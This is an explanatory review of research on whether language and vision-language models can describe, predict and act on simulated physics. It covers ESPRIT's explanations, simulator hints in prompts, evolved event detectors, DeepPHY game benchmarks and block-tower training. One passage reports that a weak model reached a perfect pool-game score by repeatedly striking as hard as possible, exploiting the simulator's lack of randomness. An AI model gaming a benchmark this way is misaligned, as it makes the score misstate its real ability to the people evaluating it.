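In the test for starting scenes, people read a description and had to pick the matching picture out of four. The three wrong pictures came from other puzzles. In the test for events, people read an account of what happened and chose from four pictures of the same puzzle, each with the red ball in a different place. The correct picture showed the only placement that solved the puzzle. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

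| Text that people read | Correct starting scene (%) | Correct ball placement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT | 23.8 | 26.8 |
| AVG | 50.8 | 36.6 |
| BiLSTM | 58.1 | 40.2 |
| Written by people | 70.2 | 44.7 |

This is a sensible test because a text must contain information about the scene to help anyone choose. It also compares the models with people on the same task.

The starting-scene test is easier than it looks, because a description that got only the general layout right would often be enough to identify the correct picture. If the three wrong pictures came from puzzles chosen at random, all three would come from other templates about 88% of the time.

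The event test is more demanding, but readers could ignore the text and use their own physical intuition to pick the placement that looks most likely to work. Showing people the pictures without any text would reveal how much this helps, but Rajani and colleagues don't report doing so. GPT's texts are a rough substitute because they contained almost nothing useful. People who read them did about as well as chance, which suggests that the pictures alone didn't help much, although bad texts may also have misled some readers.

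People did poorly even with accounts written by other people. Rajani and colleagues blame reporting bias, the habit of leaving out what seems obvious. Some workers didn't mention whether the ball rolled left or right. The readers' limits must also have contributed, because someone who reads that the red ball knocks the green one off a ledge still has to judge which of several placements would do that. The 44.7% therefore reflects both how well people describe and how well they predict, and it isn't an upper limit for a good explanation.

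The event test doesn't show whether BiLSTM's accounts were as useful as people's or clearly worse. Across 246 test puzzles, BiLSTM's accounts led to 99 correct choices (40.2%) and people's led to 110 (44.7%). If the two results are treated as independent, the 4.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The test also can't show whether AVG or BiLSTM did better. However, BiLSTM's lead over GPT is too large to put down to chance, and so is people's lead over BiLSTM in describing the starting scene.

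### GPT had to guess what the other models were told

The table-to-text models received a table of the pivotal collisions and had to describe them in readable sentences. Because the table listed only those collisions, the models didn't have to choose which ones to mention or predict how the ball would move.

GPT's prompt included no events and no goal. It also left out where the red ball had been placed, unless the description of the starting scene mentioned it, which was possible because the workers who wrote the descriptions saw the scene with the ball already in it. Suppose the prompt says that a green ball rests on a narrow black platform, then continues, "The red ball is placed and". The red ball may push the green ball to the right if it is above the green ball's left edge, or to the left if it is above the right edge, and nobody could tell from the prompt which happened. Even someone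 who knew physics well might not have scored much higher than GPT's 26.8%.

Rajani and colleagues write that it is "not fair to compare" the two kinds of model, because the table-to-text models received fine-grained details and GPT didn't. Yet in their conclusion they report that table-to-text models perform better than language models at generating valid explanations. Salesforce's *Explaining Solutions to Physical Reasoning Tasks*, a blog post by the same researchers, goes further and describes the table-to-text models as better at "qualitative physics reasoning". The experiment can't support that claim, because GPT wasn't given the information about what happened.

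GPT had other disadvantages. Rajani and colleagues limited its output to 40 tokens, although the workers' accounts averaged 45. They also describe its texts as repetitive and ungrammatical, which is strange for a pretrained language model and suggests a problem with the fine-tuning or with how they generated the text. GPT was also at chance in describing starting scenes, even though it had a list of the objects for that task. The attributes the researchers mention, such as colour and size, wouldn't have given it the objects' positions.

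A fair comparison would have given GPT the same events written out as sentences. BERT's results with written event lists in CRAFT give some reason to think this would have helped.

Rajani and colleagues kept only runs that reached the goal, so the table-to-text models could also learn to end every account with the target objects touching, whatever the table contained. Most ball placements fail, so failed runs would have been easy to produce. Including them would have shown whether a model could also explain a failure, such as why the green ball stopped short.

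### The ball that rolled the wrong way

Rajani and colleagues print three accounts of the solution to one puzzle. In the worker's account, the red ball lands on the ground, then the green ball lands on top of it and rolls to the right over a black vertical bar. In the AVG model's account, the green ball also lands on the red ball and rolls right, over a short black wall. In the BiLSTM model's account, the red ball instead knocks the green ball off a curved platform to the left, and the green ball keeps rolling left and lands on a purple floor.

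BiLSTM's account is fluent and would seem plausible to someone who hadn't seen the run, but it gets the direction of motion wrong. The model had most likely been given the correct direction, because the tables of collisions record each object's velocity, and the sign of the horizontal velocity shows which way the object is moving. The error was therefore in reporting the motion rather than predicting it. Both AVG and BiLSTM occasionally made this kind of mistake, and Rajani and colleagues concluded that their table-to-text approach wasn't adequate for learning the direction of motion.

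The researchers also measured how well the texts covered gravity, friction and collision. People read a text without seeing the scene and picked out any words that implied one of these concepts. For example, "falls" would imply gravity and "rolls" would imply friction.

| Text | Gravity (%) | Friction (%) | Collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 89.3 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| AVG | 100.4 | 61.6 | 71.8 |
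| BiLSTM | 99.2 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Written by people | 96.7 | 43.0 | 57.0 |

In their abstract, Rajani and colleagues present this as high coverage of physical concepts, even compared with human writing. But the test doesn't check whether the text is true. BiLSTM's wrong-way account contains "falls", "knocks" and "rolls", so it would count as covering all three concepts, as would an account of a different puzzle with the same words.

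The choice of words makes the friction score even harder to interpret. According to Salesforce, the words people picked most often for friction included "travel", "stuck" and "remain", but a ball can travel without friction or get stuck against a wall. "Land" was among the top words for both gravity and collision. Only 57% of the human accounts scored for collision, even though the workers were writing only about collisions and separations. They evidently described many of these events without using a word that readers recognised as a collision word.

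Longer texts also have an advantage, because each extra sentence is another chance to use a word that counts toward the coverage score. People's accounts had a 43% chance of containing a friction word. At twice the length, with such words appearing at the same rate, the chance would have been 1 − 0.57² ≈ 68%, almost as high as BiLSTM's score. Rajani and colleagues note that the table-to-text models tended to write long, detailed descriptions, and suggest that this came from the models' earlier training on basketball reports. They don't correct the coverage scores for length.

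AVG's 100.4% for gravity can't be a share of texts, because a share can't exceed 100%. With 246 test puzzles, it would correspond to 247 texts, so perhaps someone counted one text twice.

### Near-copies in the test set

Rajani and colleagues wanted models that could handle unfamiliar situations. They begin their abstract by claiming that neural networks can't generalise to scenarios unseen during training, and Salesforce describes the result as "generalizable". But the researchers split the puzzles at random into 1,950 for training, 245 for choosing the best version of each model and 246 for testing. Each of the 25 templates contributed about 78 puzzles to the training set and about 10 to the test set, so almost every test puzzle shared its template with dozens of training puzzles.

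The gap that Bakhtin and colleagues found between familiar and new templates persisted in later work. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the methods tried on the one-ball puzzles. The best scores were 86 out of 100 on familiar templates and 56 on new ones. Those scores are for placing the ball, and the gap may be larger or smaller for written explanations.

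A text model can also exploit templates. If the red ball nearly always solves one kind of puzzle by knocking the green object off a ledge, a model can recognise the template from a few records and write the stock explanation. That explanation will usually be roughly right, and it may even help readers find the correct ball placement, since solutions to related puzzles tend to have the ball in similar places. BiLSTM's wrong-way account might be a stock explanation applied to a puzzle it didn't fit, though one example isn't enough to tell.

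Researchers could easily measure how well a model would score this way. For each test puzzle, they could copy the account that a worker wrote for the most similar training puzzle and see how well people match the copy to the right picture. If the copies did as well as BiLSTM, BiLSTM's score would not show that it had used the details of the run. Rajani and colleagues do not report this comparison. Keeping a few whole templates out of the training set would have been a stricter test, and the data would have allowed it.

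The same problem affects the event picker. Within a template, pivotal collisions probably tend to happen at similar times and places. A classifier that had learned those times and places would do well on the test set, but what it had learned would be of little use in a scene with a new layout.

### What became of the dataset

Rajani and colleagues released their data hoping other researchers would use it. They suggested, for instance, that a program that learns to solve physical puzzles by trial and error could learn faster if it also read descriptions of what happens in them.

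The later papers discussed here mention ESPRIT but don't build on its data. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes it in two sentences as a framework that combines physical reasoning with explanations. Some descriptions of it are inaccurate. Melnik and colleagues list it among the advanced solutions to PHYRE, although it never chooses where to put the ball and they give no score for it. Mao and colleagues group it with PHYRE as a test of finding starting conditions that lead to a goal, but ESPRIT's models started with a solution somebody else had found.

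Researchers have since collected their own material. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) went back to PHYRE scenes, but used programs to label events automatically instead of using ESPRIT's human labels. In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on real and AI-generated videos, partly because they consider simulated scenes too simple. Their questions about why something happened are multiple-choice, and they designed the wrong answers to be physically plausible and fit the video, so a model can't pick the right one just by looking for physics words.

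CLEVRER-Humans includes the closest thing to a successor to ESPRIT, although describing scenes wasn't its main purpose. Mao and colleagues needed descriptions of events in more than a thousand videos. They asked people to write 1,724 descriptions for 100 videos, then trained small networks on them to write the rest. Like ESPRIT's table-to-text models, the networks worked from the simulator's records of positions and velocities. With so few examples, using these records worked much better than using the images.

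The networks that described pairs of objects were trained on what people had written about things that happened, so they had no examples of two objects that didn't interact. A network trained on these descriptions alone would often report an interaction between objects that never met, a problem ESPRIT's data could also have caused. Mao and colleagues added a hand-written rule that first checked from the objects' paths whether they approached each other, collided or moved together. If they did none of these, the network wrote nothing about them.

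People then watched each video and judged whether the described event had taken place. The rule raised the share of correct descriptions from 80.6% to 87.2%. BiLSTM's description of the green ball rolling left would have failed this check, even if it contained many physics words.

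## Do descriptions of physical events help language models explain and act?

ESPRIT's table-to-text models turned lists of collisions into paragraphs for people to read. Researchers have also given this kind of text to language models to see whether it helps them answer questions about a scene or choose actions in it. It usually does, but the more of the answer the text already contains, the less of the success is due to the language model.

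### Putting the simulator's result in the prompt

In *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the idea, the text added to the prompt could state the answer. The researchers wrote 39 kinds of textbook-style question about motion, friction, falling, throwing, collisions and slopes. One asks which of two baseballs lands first if somebody throws both horizontally from the same height, one faster than the other. A small language model, trained on 200,000 pairs of questions and code, turned each question into a scene for the physics simulator MuJoCo. The researchers ran the scene and added the result to the prompt as a hint, in this case that both balls take the same time to hit the ground.

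With five solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 38.2% of the questions correctly without hints and 84.2% with them. Because the hint about the baseballs is the answer, the higher score mostly measures reading comprehension. Instruct-GPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, answered 99.1% correctly with the same examples and hints.

When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 false hints, its score fell to 39.6%, about the same as with no hints. The drop shows that GPT-3 was using the hints, although a model that copied every false one would have scored close to zero. Perhaps GPT-3 sometimes answered against a hint, or perhaps some hints stayed true, since "the same" has no obvious opposite to swap in. In another test, the solved examples contained hints but the final question didn't, so GPT-3 had to write its own. This helped less than a hint from MuJoCo, which suggests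 that GPT-3 still needed the simulator to work out what would happen.

### A small model describes the scene for a larger one

The questions in *Mind's Eye* were written in text. With an image or a video, a system has to identify the objects and what they are doing. In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues (2024) used PaliGemma for this, a vision-language model with three billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used supervised fine-tuning to train it to describe simulated scenes, then gave its descriptions to larger models along with the image and the question.

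The experiments used CLEVRER and a new dataset, Falling Tower, in which the model has to judge whether a stack of objects will stay up. They also included a copy of the small model fine-tuned to answer the questions directly.

| Model | Tower stability, without → with description (%) | CLEVRER explanatory, whole questions (%) | CLEVRER counterfactual, whole questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6 → 85.1 | 30.7 → 41.6 | 18.7 → 28.2 |
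| GPT-4o-mini | 53.1 → 84.7 | 9.3 → 26.8 | 15.6 → 17.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 → 84.9 | 15.7 → 35.6 | 17.6 → 26.2 |
| Small model answering alone | 87.6 | 94.7 | 68.4 |

On the tower task, the three large models scored within half a point of one another and slightly below the small model answering alone. The large models were probably repeating the small model's judgment of stability. If they had been working out the physics themselves, the stronger ones should have benefited more from the descriptions.

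On CLEVRER, the small model alone did far better than any large model did with the small model's descriptions. The small model had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of questions in the same format and could pick up clues in their wording. Still, a description written before the question is known will inevitably omit details that some questions need. Balazadeh and colleagues suggest that descriptions containing counterfactual information might help more. The small model would then be doing the counterfactual reasoning too.

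A model can describe a tower accurately and still judge its stability poorly. After fine-tuning only on questions about which objects were in the tower and how they were arranged, the small model answered all of those questions correctly, but its score on tower stability stayed at 39.1%.

Ordinary narration also helped GPT-4o more than a frame-by-frame list of positions and speeds. The list raised its score on whole explanatory questions only to 34.9%. Balazadeh and colleagues think that large models process ordinary language better than technical formats. But the small model received only eight frames of each video, so many of its numbers may have been wrong.

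They also tested the method on 20 photographs of real, 3D-printed towers. With descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy on tower stability rose from 55% to 70%, a difference of three photographs, while Gemini did slightly worse. Twenty photographs are too few to tell how well the method carries over to real objects.

### Evolving a program that detects bounces

Memery and Subr start from the simulation trace, which avoids guessing speeds from images. The trace is accurate but too long and detailed for a language model to use easily, so they translate it into a short list of labelled events. Unlike in ESPRIT, nobody marks the events, and the system has to create its own event detectors.

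The method starts with twelve labels for each game, which for PHYRE include "bounce", "rolling object", "lose support" and "wedged". For each label, a language model writes a short Python program that finds every stretch of time in a trace when the event happens and returns it with the objects involved. Another program scores this program on a set of traces. The language model then receives a good earlier program with its score and tries to write a better one. Several populations of programs evolve in parallel, and from time to time copies of a good program replace the weaker half of the populations. A search covers about 5,000 candidate programs.

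One of the resulting bounce detectors is for I-PHYRE, a game in which the player removes blocks so that red balls fall out of the scene. The detector calculates each moving object's vertical velocity from successive frames. It records a bounce when the velocity is below −0.01 in one interval and above 0.01 in the next, which comments in the code describe as falling and then rising.

Memery and Subr's program may have up and down reversed. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) lists the coordinates of an I-PHYRE scene in which balls lie on a block with a larger vertical coordinate than theirs, so the vertical coordinate increases downwards. Unless Memery and Subr flipped the coordinates first, their program detects the top of a jump, where an object stops rising and starts to fall.

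The search wouldn't necessarily catch such a mistake, because the score doesn't depend on whether a detector matches its label:

score = ρ + η − λ − ψ

To calculate ρ, the scoring program compares every pair of traces in two ways. It measures how far apart the same objects are on average, frame by frame, and how differently the detected events are spread over time. ρ is the correlation between these two distances, so it is high when a detector gives similar results for similar runs and different results for different ones. η is higher for a detector that behaves unlike those already in the library. λ penalizes length by a fifth of the natural logarithm of the number of lines, so a program of 117 lines, the average for PHYRE, loses 0.95. ψ penalizes slow programs by up to 1. A detector of jump tops could score as well as a detector of bounces, since runs with many bounces tend to have many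 jumps. Memery and Subr warn that a high score doesn't guarantee physically valid detections.

They run the whole search ten times, group the programs for each label by behavior, and keep one from each group. These programs then vote. Detections that involve the same objects and are close together in time and space count as one event if the votes for it have enough weight.

The researchers tune the weights with a test much like ESPRIT's, but with a language model in place of human readers. The model sees pictures of a run and eight summaries, seven written about other runs, and has to pick the right one. Weights are rated higher when they lead to more correct choices. This rewards labels that mean something to a reader, but a detector could still help tell runs apart even if it mislabels what it detects.

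For one pool shot, the final list has seven events. The cue strikes at step 0, balls collide at a high angle at steps 11 and 48, balls spin at about steps 11 and 128, and balls drop into pockets at steps 140 and 265.

### Better summaries from the same simulator

To test whether such lists lead to better explanations, Memery and Subr showed 100 people videos of simulated runs, each with one summary written by a language model, and asked them to rate the summary's accuracy from 1 to 7. Some summaries were based on images of the run, and others on the first image and a list of events. People rated the summaries based on event lists as more accurate. Ratings did not differ significantly between lists whose labels the researchers had chosen and lists whose labels a language model had chosen.

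Two of the printed examples, apparently of the same PHYRE run, show how a list of events can help. In the summary written from images, a red ball hits a jar, which then knocks a green bar along. In the summary written from the list of events, the ball moves the bar. A model can easily mistake which object moved the bar when it has to guess what happened between frames, but the list records which objects touched.

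The ratings are therefore evidence of better input. The simulator computed what happened, the detectors identified some of the events, and the language model described them in sentences. The model could do this without any physical understanding, and its mistakes sometimes show that it lacks it. In one printed summary of a pool shot, the cue ball drops into a pocket, other balls keep moving, and then the cue ball drops into a pocket again. The event list records several pocketed balls, but anyone picturing the table would realise that the same ball can't go down twice in one shot.

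### Three games in DeepPHY

Acting on a scene is a harder test, because the model has to choose an action before seeing its result. Xu and colleagues built DeepPHY to test this by converting six physics games into a form that vision-language models can play. The games include PHYRE, I-PHYRE and the realistic billiards simulator Pooltool. Many of the images have numbers and grids drawn on them to make it easier to refer to objects and places. In most of the games, the model picks from a menu instead of giving exact coordinates.

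- In PHYRE, the model chooses one of 25 squares and one of five sizes for the red ball, and gets ten attempts.
- In I-PHYRE, it lists which blocks to remove and when, also with ten attempts.
- In Pooltool, it chooses one of three speeds and one of nine ways of striking the cue ball, and has up to 15 shots to pot the 9-ball.

After a failure, the model receives a record of what it tried and what happened. DeepPHY mainly tests the model's ability to use that record to revise its plan.

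In the original study, OpenAI's o3 did best on PHYRE, solving 2.9% of the puzzles at the first attempt and 23.1% within ten. Random play solved 7.6% within ten. *ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores for leading companies' models, using a finer grid for PHYRE.

| Player | PHYRE, ten attempts (%) | I-PHYRE, ten attempts (%) | Pooltool, 15 shots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
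| o3 | 30.8 | 86.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 49.0 |

The models in the table date from 2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable, so the table doesn't show what current models can do.

A model that solves half of the I-PHYRE puzzles does no better than random play. Pooltool scores can also mislead. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models tested, succeeded every time by repeatedly hitting the ball as hard as possible until the 9-ball went in. The researchers attributed its perfect score to this habit and the simulator's lack of randomness.

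### Learning from a failed attempt

Memery and Subr used these three games to test whether event lists help a model act. After each failed attempt, the model received either images of what had happened, as in DeepPHY, or a list of detected events. In both cases, it also had the image of the starting scene. They allowed ten attempts in each game and tested open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Here are the results for the smallest model and one of the two largest.

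| Model and feedback | PHYRE (%) | I-PHYRE (%) | Pooltool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 2B, images | 8.1 | 21.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3.5 2B, events with human-chosen labels | 9.3 | 36.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-3.5 2B, events with model-chosen labels | 9.7 | 35.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen-3.6 27B, images | 13.2 | 45.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen-3.6 27B, events with human-chosen labels | 22.2 | 55.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen-3.6 27B, events with model-chosen labels | 22.7 | 51.6 | 87.4 |

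Both models improved by a large margin in Pooltool. In PHYRE, the larger model clearly improved, but the smaller model's gain was well within the variation between runs. So a model apparently needs some ability of its own to use the lists in PHYRE.

Memery and Subr don't report scores for random play. In the two DeepPHY studies, random play solved 53% and 63% of the I-PHYRE puzzles within ten attempts. By that comparison, the 27B model did worse than random play when given images and about as well when given event lists. A model can do worse than random play if it uses up its attempts on small variations of a plan that doesn't work. Event lists may have helped partly by getting the model to try something different.

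In Pooltool, random play had a 48% success rate within 15 shots. If every shot had the same chance of success, the rate within ten shots would be about 35%, far below 86.5%. But there are only 27 shots to choose from, so a rough idea of what went wrong may be enough to find a better one.

In PHYRE, the model must also answer counterfactual questions. Suppose the red ball landed to the right of the green one and pushed it away from its target. A list of events can record that collision, but the model still has to work out what would happen if the red ball started two squares further left. Even with such lists as feedback, the 27B model failed on almost four out of five puzzles.

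Some of those failures may occur because the puzzle can't be solved with any of the placements allowed. Memery and Subr's version has 64 squares and three ball sizes, which gives 192 possible placements. Trying all 192 on each puzzle would be an easy way to find the share that can be solved, which is the highest possible score.

It's also unclear why the event lists helped. The labels that a language model proposed for PHYRE include "rest position", "rest state", "settling state" and "static support", which overlap heavily and describe things that aren't moving, yet they worked as well as the researchers' own list. So the gain doesn't seem to depend on well-chosen concepts, and any short, roughly accurate record of the run might work as well. The image-based prompts were also several times longer, at least in the summary task, and small models may have trouble with long prompts. Giving the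 model false or shuffled event lists, as Liu and colleagues did with hints, would help to separate these explanations, but Memery and Subr don't report such a test.

The search for detectors contributes less than the lists themselves. In Pooltool, another Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, scored 45.8% with images and 80.7% with the evolved detectors. It still scored 73.4% with a set of detectors that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote without the evolutionary search or the voting.

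The detectors also sometimes fire at the wrong time or place. Some I-PHYRE detectors treated a change of position between frames as a speed, although the frames weren't evenly spaced in time. Each library also works in only one game, though the method can be repeated in a new one. A detector for "cushion rebound" is no use in PHYRE, and even the two separate detectors for "bounce" have only their name in common.

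### Which part does the physics?

A combined system can score well even if its language model can't predict what will happen in a scene. A simple way to test whether the model can is to ask it for predictions as well. In the 2025 study, Xu and colleagues asked models to predict the result of each action as they chose it. On PHYRE, this lowered the scores of 12 of the 16 models, including o3, which fell from 23.1% to 21.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 2.5% to 12.9%.

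Xu and colleagues conclude that models can describe physical events correctly but can't use those descriptions to control what happens. Their main example comes from Kinetix, another of the six games, where Claude Sonnet 4 had to operate the motors of a robotic arm. It predicted that the arm would swing towards a green object, then gave the same commands at attempts 1 and 5 and almost the same ones at attempt 12. But that statement mainly restates the model's goal, whereas a real prediction would follow from the commands and change with them. The example is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the physics and merely failed to apply it.

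The 2026 study separates the two jobs more cleanly. One model proposes actions, and a second estimates how likely each is to succeed, so that the system can pick the most promising. With o3 in both roles, adding the forecasts apparently made the choices worse, as the score fell from 30.8% to 25.6% on PHYRE and from 86.7% to 76.7% on I-PHYRE. Xu and colleagues also trained small Qwen models for both roles on these two games. Their predictor learned from equal numbers of successful and failed actions, labelled by the simulator. It raised the PHYRE score of a three-billion-parameter action-proposing model from 34.5% to 39.5%. This system chooses actions without the simulator, so the predictor must have learned something useful from it in training, whether general physics or patterns specific to these two games.

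Memery and Subr try the opposite arrangement, in which the language model specifies the goal precisely and a simulator predicts the outcome of each shot. Someone states a goal in words, such as bouncing the cue ball off two cushions before potting the eight ball. The model translates it into a small program that checks the list of events for two cushion rebounds, then a hit on the eight ball, then the eight ball in a pocket. A search procedure tries up to 1,000 shots in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest score from the program. Giving partial credit for each condition met led to more successes than scoring each shot pass or fail, however many shots the search could try.

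## Does training on images of simulated scenes teach rules that carry over?

When a simulator supplies hints or tests pool shots, the language model doesn't have to work out the physics itself. Researchers have also tried to train vision-language models to judge the physics in a new picture without a simulator. Block towers suit this well because the rule for whether a tower stands is simple and a simulator can check any tower. A model that has learned the rule should be able to apply it to taller towers, photographs, and other questions that depend on it.

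A tower stands if, at each level, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the block underneath. Suppose equal blocks are 10 cm wide and each one sits 4 cm further right than the one below. Two blocks stand, because 4 cm is less than half a block. With three, the upper two fall because their combined centre of mass is 6 cm to the right of the bottom block's centre, which is more than half a block, even though each block looks well supported by the one below. A model that compared only neighbouring blocks would get every two-block tower right and make more mistakes on taller ones.

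### Towers, pyramids and photographs

In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2-VL models on simulated pictures of stacked blocks. Some pictures showed towers of two to seven blocks, and the model had to say whether the tower would fall. Others showed pyramids of 3, 6, 10 or 15 blocks, one of them red, and the model had to say whether any other block would fall if the red one weren't there. Each model learned by supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures paired with the right answers.

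Before training, the larger model, with seven billion parameters, scored close to chance. After training, it got 61% to 91% of new pictures right, depending on the number of blocks, when that number was within its training range. People averaged 63% on the towers and 72% on the pyramids. The model had gone through its 10,000 training examples ten times, so outscoring people is weak evidence that it has better physical intuition.

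Some of what the models learned carried over to towers of other heights. Models trained on towers of two to four blocks also beat the untrained models on towers of five to seven, though their accuracy fell as the towers grew. A model that looked only at neighbouring blocks would show this decline, but people showed it too, scoring 71% on three-block towers and 56% on seven-block ones. Models trained on tall towers only matched, on tall towers, the models that had seen nothing above four blocks.

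A set of 100 photographs of real wooden towers with two to four blocks was a harder test. The model trained on simulated towers of the same heights beat chance only on the four-block towers. The question and the number of blocks hadn't changed, so the model must have relied partly on how the simulated pictures looked.

Models trained on towers still couldn't answer the pyramid question, and models trained on pyramids still couldn't judge towers. This is especially striking for the smallest pyramid, which has two blocks at the bottom and one on top. The red block is never the top one, so removing it leaves one block resting on another. Anyone who can answer the question for this pyramid can therefore judge a two-block tower. The researchers compared how likely the model was to say "Yes" and "No", so badly formatted answers can't explain these failures.

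A model trained on 5,000 pictures of each kind did well on both questions, only slightly worse than models trained on 10,000 of one kind, so a model of this size can learn both. The jointly trained model also did somewhat better on the photographs, although the joint models that were best on short simulated towers tended to do poorly on photographs of two- and three-block towers. These results don't show transfer between the questions, because the model was trained on correct answers to both.

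Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also trained a model on people's answers instead of the simulator's. Only 63.5% of those answers were right, yet the model became considerably better at judging actual stability, and it did better on photographs than the model trained on correct answers. It also agreed more with people about the photographs, with a Cohen's κ of 0.31 against 0.10 for the other model. Cohen's κ is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. Perhaps people's answers reflect how unstable a tower looks, which is similar in a photograph, while training on correct answers leads a model to pick up details found only in simulated pictures. The study doesn't test that explanation, and training on people's answers didn't help with pyramids either.

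### Learning by moving blocks

Many psychologists think that children learn physics partly by handling things and seeing what happens. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't give a model that experience, since the model only copies answers. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) therefore compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which rewards depended on the tower that resulted from the model's actions.

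They used a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and two sets of simulated pictures. In one, the top block of a tower is off-centre. In the other, a loose block lies on the floor beside the tower. These gave four tasks:

- judge whether the tower with the off-centre block is stable
- move the top block left or right to the most stable position
- move the loose block left or right until it lines up with the tower
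- move the loose block sideways and up, onto the top of the tower

For each move, the model answers with one or two whole numbers. In reinforcement learning, it writes 16 answers to each picture, and training makes the ones that earn more than average more likely. The size of the push depends on

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

A right answer to the stability question earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and an unreadable one earns −1. If 12 of the 16 answers are right and the rest are wrong, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. A move that leaves the tower stable earns 20e^(−d²) points, where d is the block's distance from the best position, so a perfect move earns 20. In the sideways tasks, a move that leaves the tower unstable earns 2e^(−d²) − 2, which is never above zero. An unreadable move earns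 −5 points.

The supervised models were instead trained on the best answer for each picture. Each model was trained on 10,000 pictures from one task, then evaluated on all four tests. Each cell in the table gives the number for reinforcement learning first, then the number for supervised fine-tuning.

| Training task | Test: judge stability (best possible score 1) | Test: move top block (best 20) | Test: move loose block sideways (best 20) | Test: move loose block sideways and up (best 20) |
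|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 0.943 / 0.969 | 10.626 / 12.170 | −0.373 / −0.373 | −0.723 / −0.759 |
| Move top block | 0.788 / 0.624 | 19.999 / 20 | −0.152 / −0.256 | −0.535 / −0.582 |
| Move loose block sideways | 0.503 / 0.596 | 0.042 / −0.06 | 19.998 / 20 | 3.738 / −5 |
| Move loose block sideways and up | −0.264 / 0.506 | 0.75 / −0.214 | 5.396 / 19.316 | 17.313 / 19.86 |

Both methods worked very well on the trained task, and supervised fine-tuning was as good or slightly better on all four tasks. On tasks the model hadn't been trained on, most scores fell sharply. The clearest failure to transfer was between the two tasks that involve moving a block sideways. They differ only in where the block starts and how far it has to go, but a model that centred the top block almost perfectly scored below zero on the task with the loose block.

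The best sign of transfer between moving blocks and judging stability comes from a model that had learned by reinforcement to centre the top block. It then judged stability with 78.8% accuracy, against 62.4% for the supervised version. In these towers, every block except the top one is perfectly in line, so the tower is stable whenever the top block is less than half a block off-centre. Both tasks therefore depend on measuring the top block's offset. But the best move is always to the middle, so a model could learn it without learning how much overhang makes a tower fall.

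Reinforcement learning does give the model some information about that, because bad moves leave the tower unstable and earn much less reward. This might explain why it beat supervised fine-tuning here. However, when the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to move the top block, the supervised version transferred somewhat to judging stability, while the versions trained by reinforcement learning did not. Qwen3-VL-8B also judged stability better than chance before any of this training, so the training accounts for only part of the 0.788.

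Most of the scores of 10.6 and 12.2 in the opposite direction could come from doing nothing, so they don't necessarily show half of the skill. A model that always answered 0 would leave every stable tower standing and earn up to 20 for each. If half of the towers were stable to begin with, it would average up to 10.

Some of the other low scores reflect answers in the wrong form. The supervised model trained to move the loose block sideways got exactly −5 on the two-number task, the penalty for an unreadable answer, so it evidently never gave two usable numbers. The reinforcement-trained model that had learned the two-number task often gave two numbers on the sideways task, which asked for one. Counting only its readable answers raises its score from 5.4 to 12.8. Unreadable answers also explain the −0.264. Of that model's 10,000 answers, 5,770 were unreadable, and 74% of the rest were right.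 The readable answers may not cover a fair sample of the pictures, but the model clearly kept some ability to judge a tower.

Formatting can't explain the models' poor results on photographs of the same kind of wooden towers as before. The models trained to judge stability got 60% right after reinforcement learning and 59% after supervised fine-tuning, both below the human average. With 100 photographs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so neither result is clearly better than guessing.

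### Would more practice have helped?

When a model sees one picture and makes one move, it never sees what its move did, so the task captures only a little of what handling blocks involves. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tried a longer version, in which the model saw a tower and a loose block, then two moves, each followed by its result, and then had to make a move itself. Qwen3-VL-8B learned this version well, but it couldn't then do the one-picture version, and the model trained on the one-picture version couldn't do the longer one. Even in the longer version, the model didn't choose the first two moves. A model that could push a block, see it fall and try again might learn something different.

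The researchers tried several other changes, mostly on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had shown even less transfer. Letting the model write out its reasoning didn't help, and neither did training it for longer. Over as many as 48,000 steps, it lost the little transfer it had shown from moving a block in two directions to moving it in one. They also used reinforcement learning to train it first to move the loose block sideways and then to judge towers with an off-centre top block. Even after practising sideways moves and seeing that kind of picture, it couldn't move the top block to the middle.

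This model remembered both tasks it had trained on, although it often got the first task's answer format wrong. A supervised model trained in the same order soon forgot the first task, but mixing examples of the two tasks prevented most of the forgetting. So reinforcement learning may be better than supervised training at preserving old skills, which is different from extending them to new tasks.

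In one experiment, something useful did carry over. The researchers took Qwen2.5-VL-7B at various points in its training on moving the top block, then gave it up to 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning on judging stability. The model with no block-moving training needed 25 steps to reach chance level. Models first trained to move the block by supervised fine-tuning were above chance after five steps and scored between 0.778 and 0.844 after 100. Those first trained by reinforcement learning scored between 0.588 and 0.749, and the one with the most block-moving training scored lowest.

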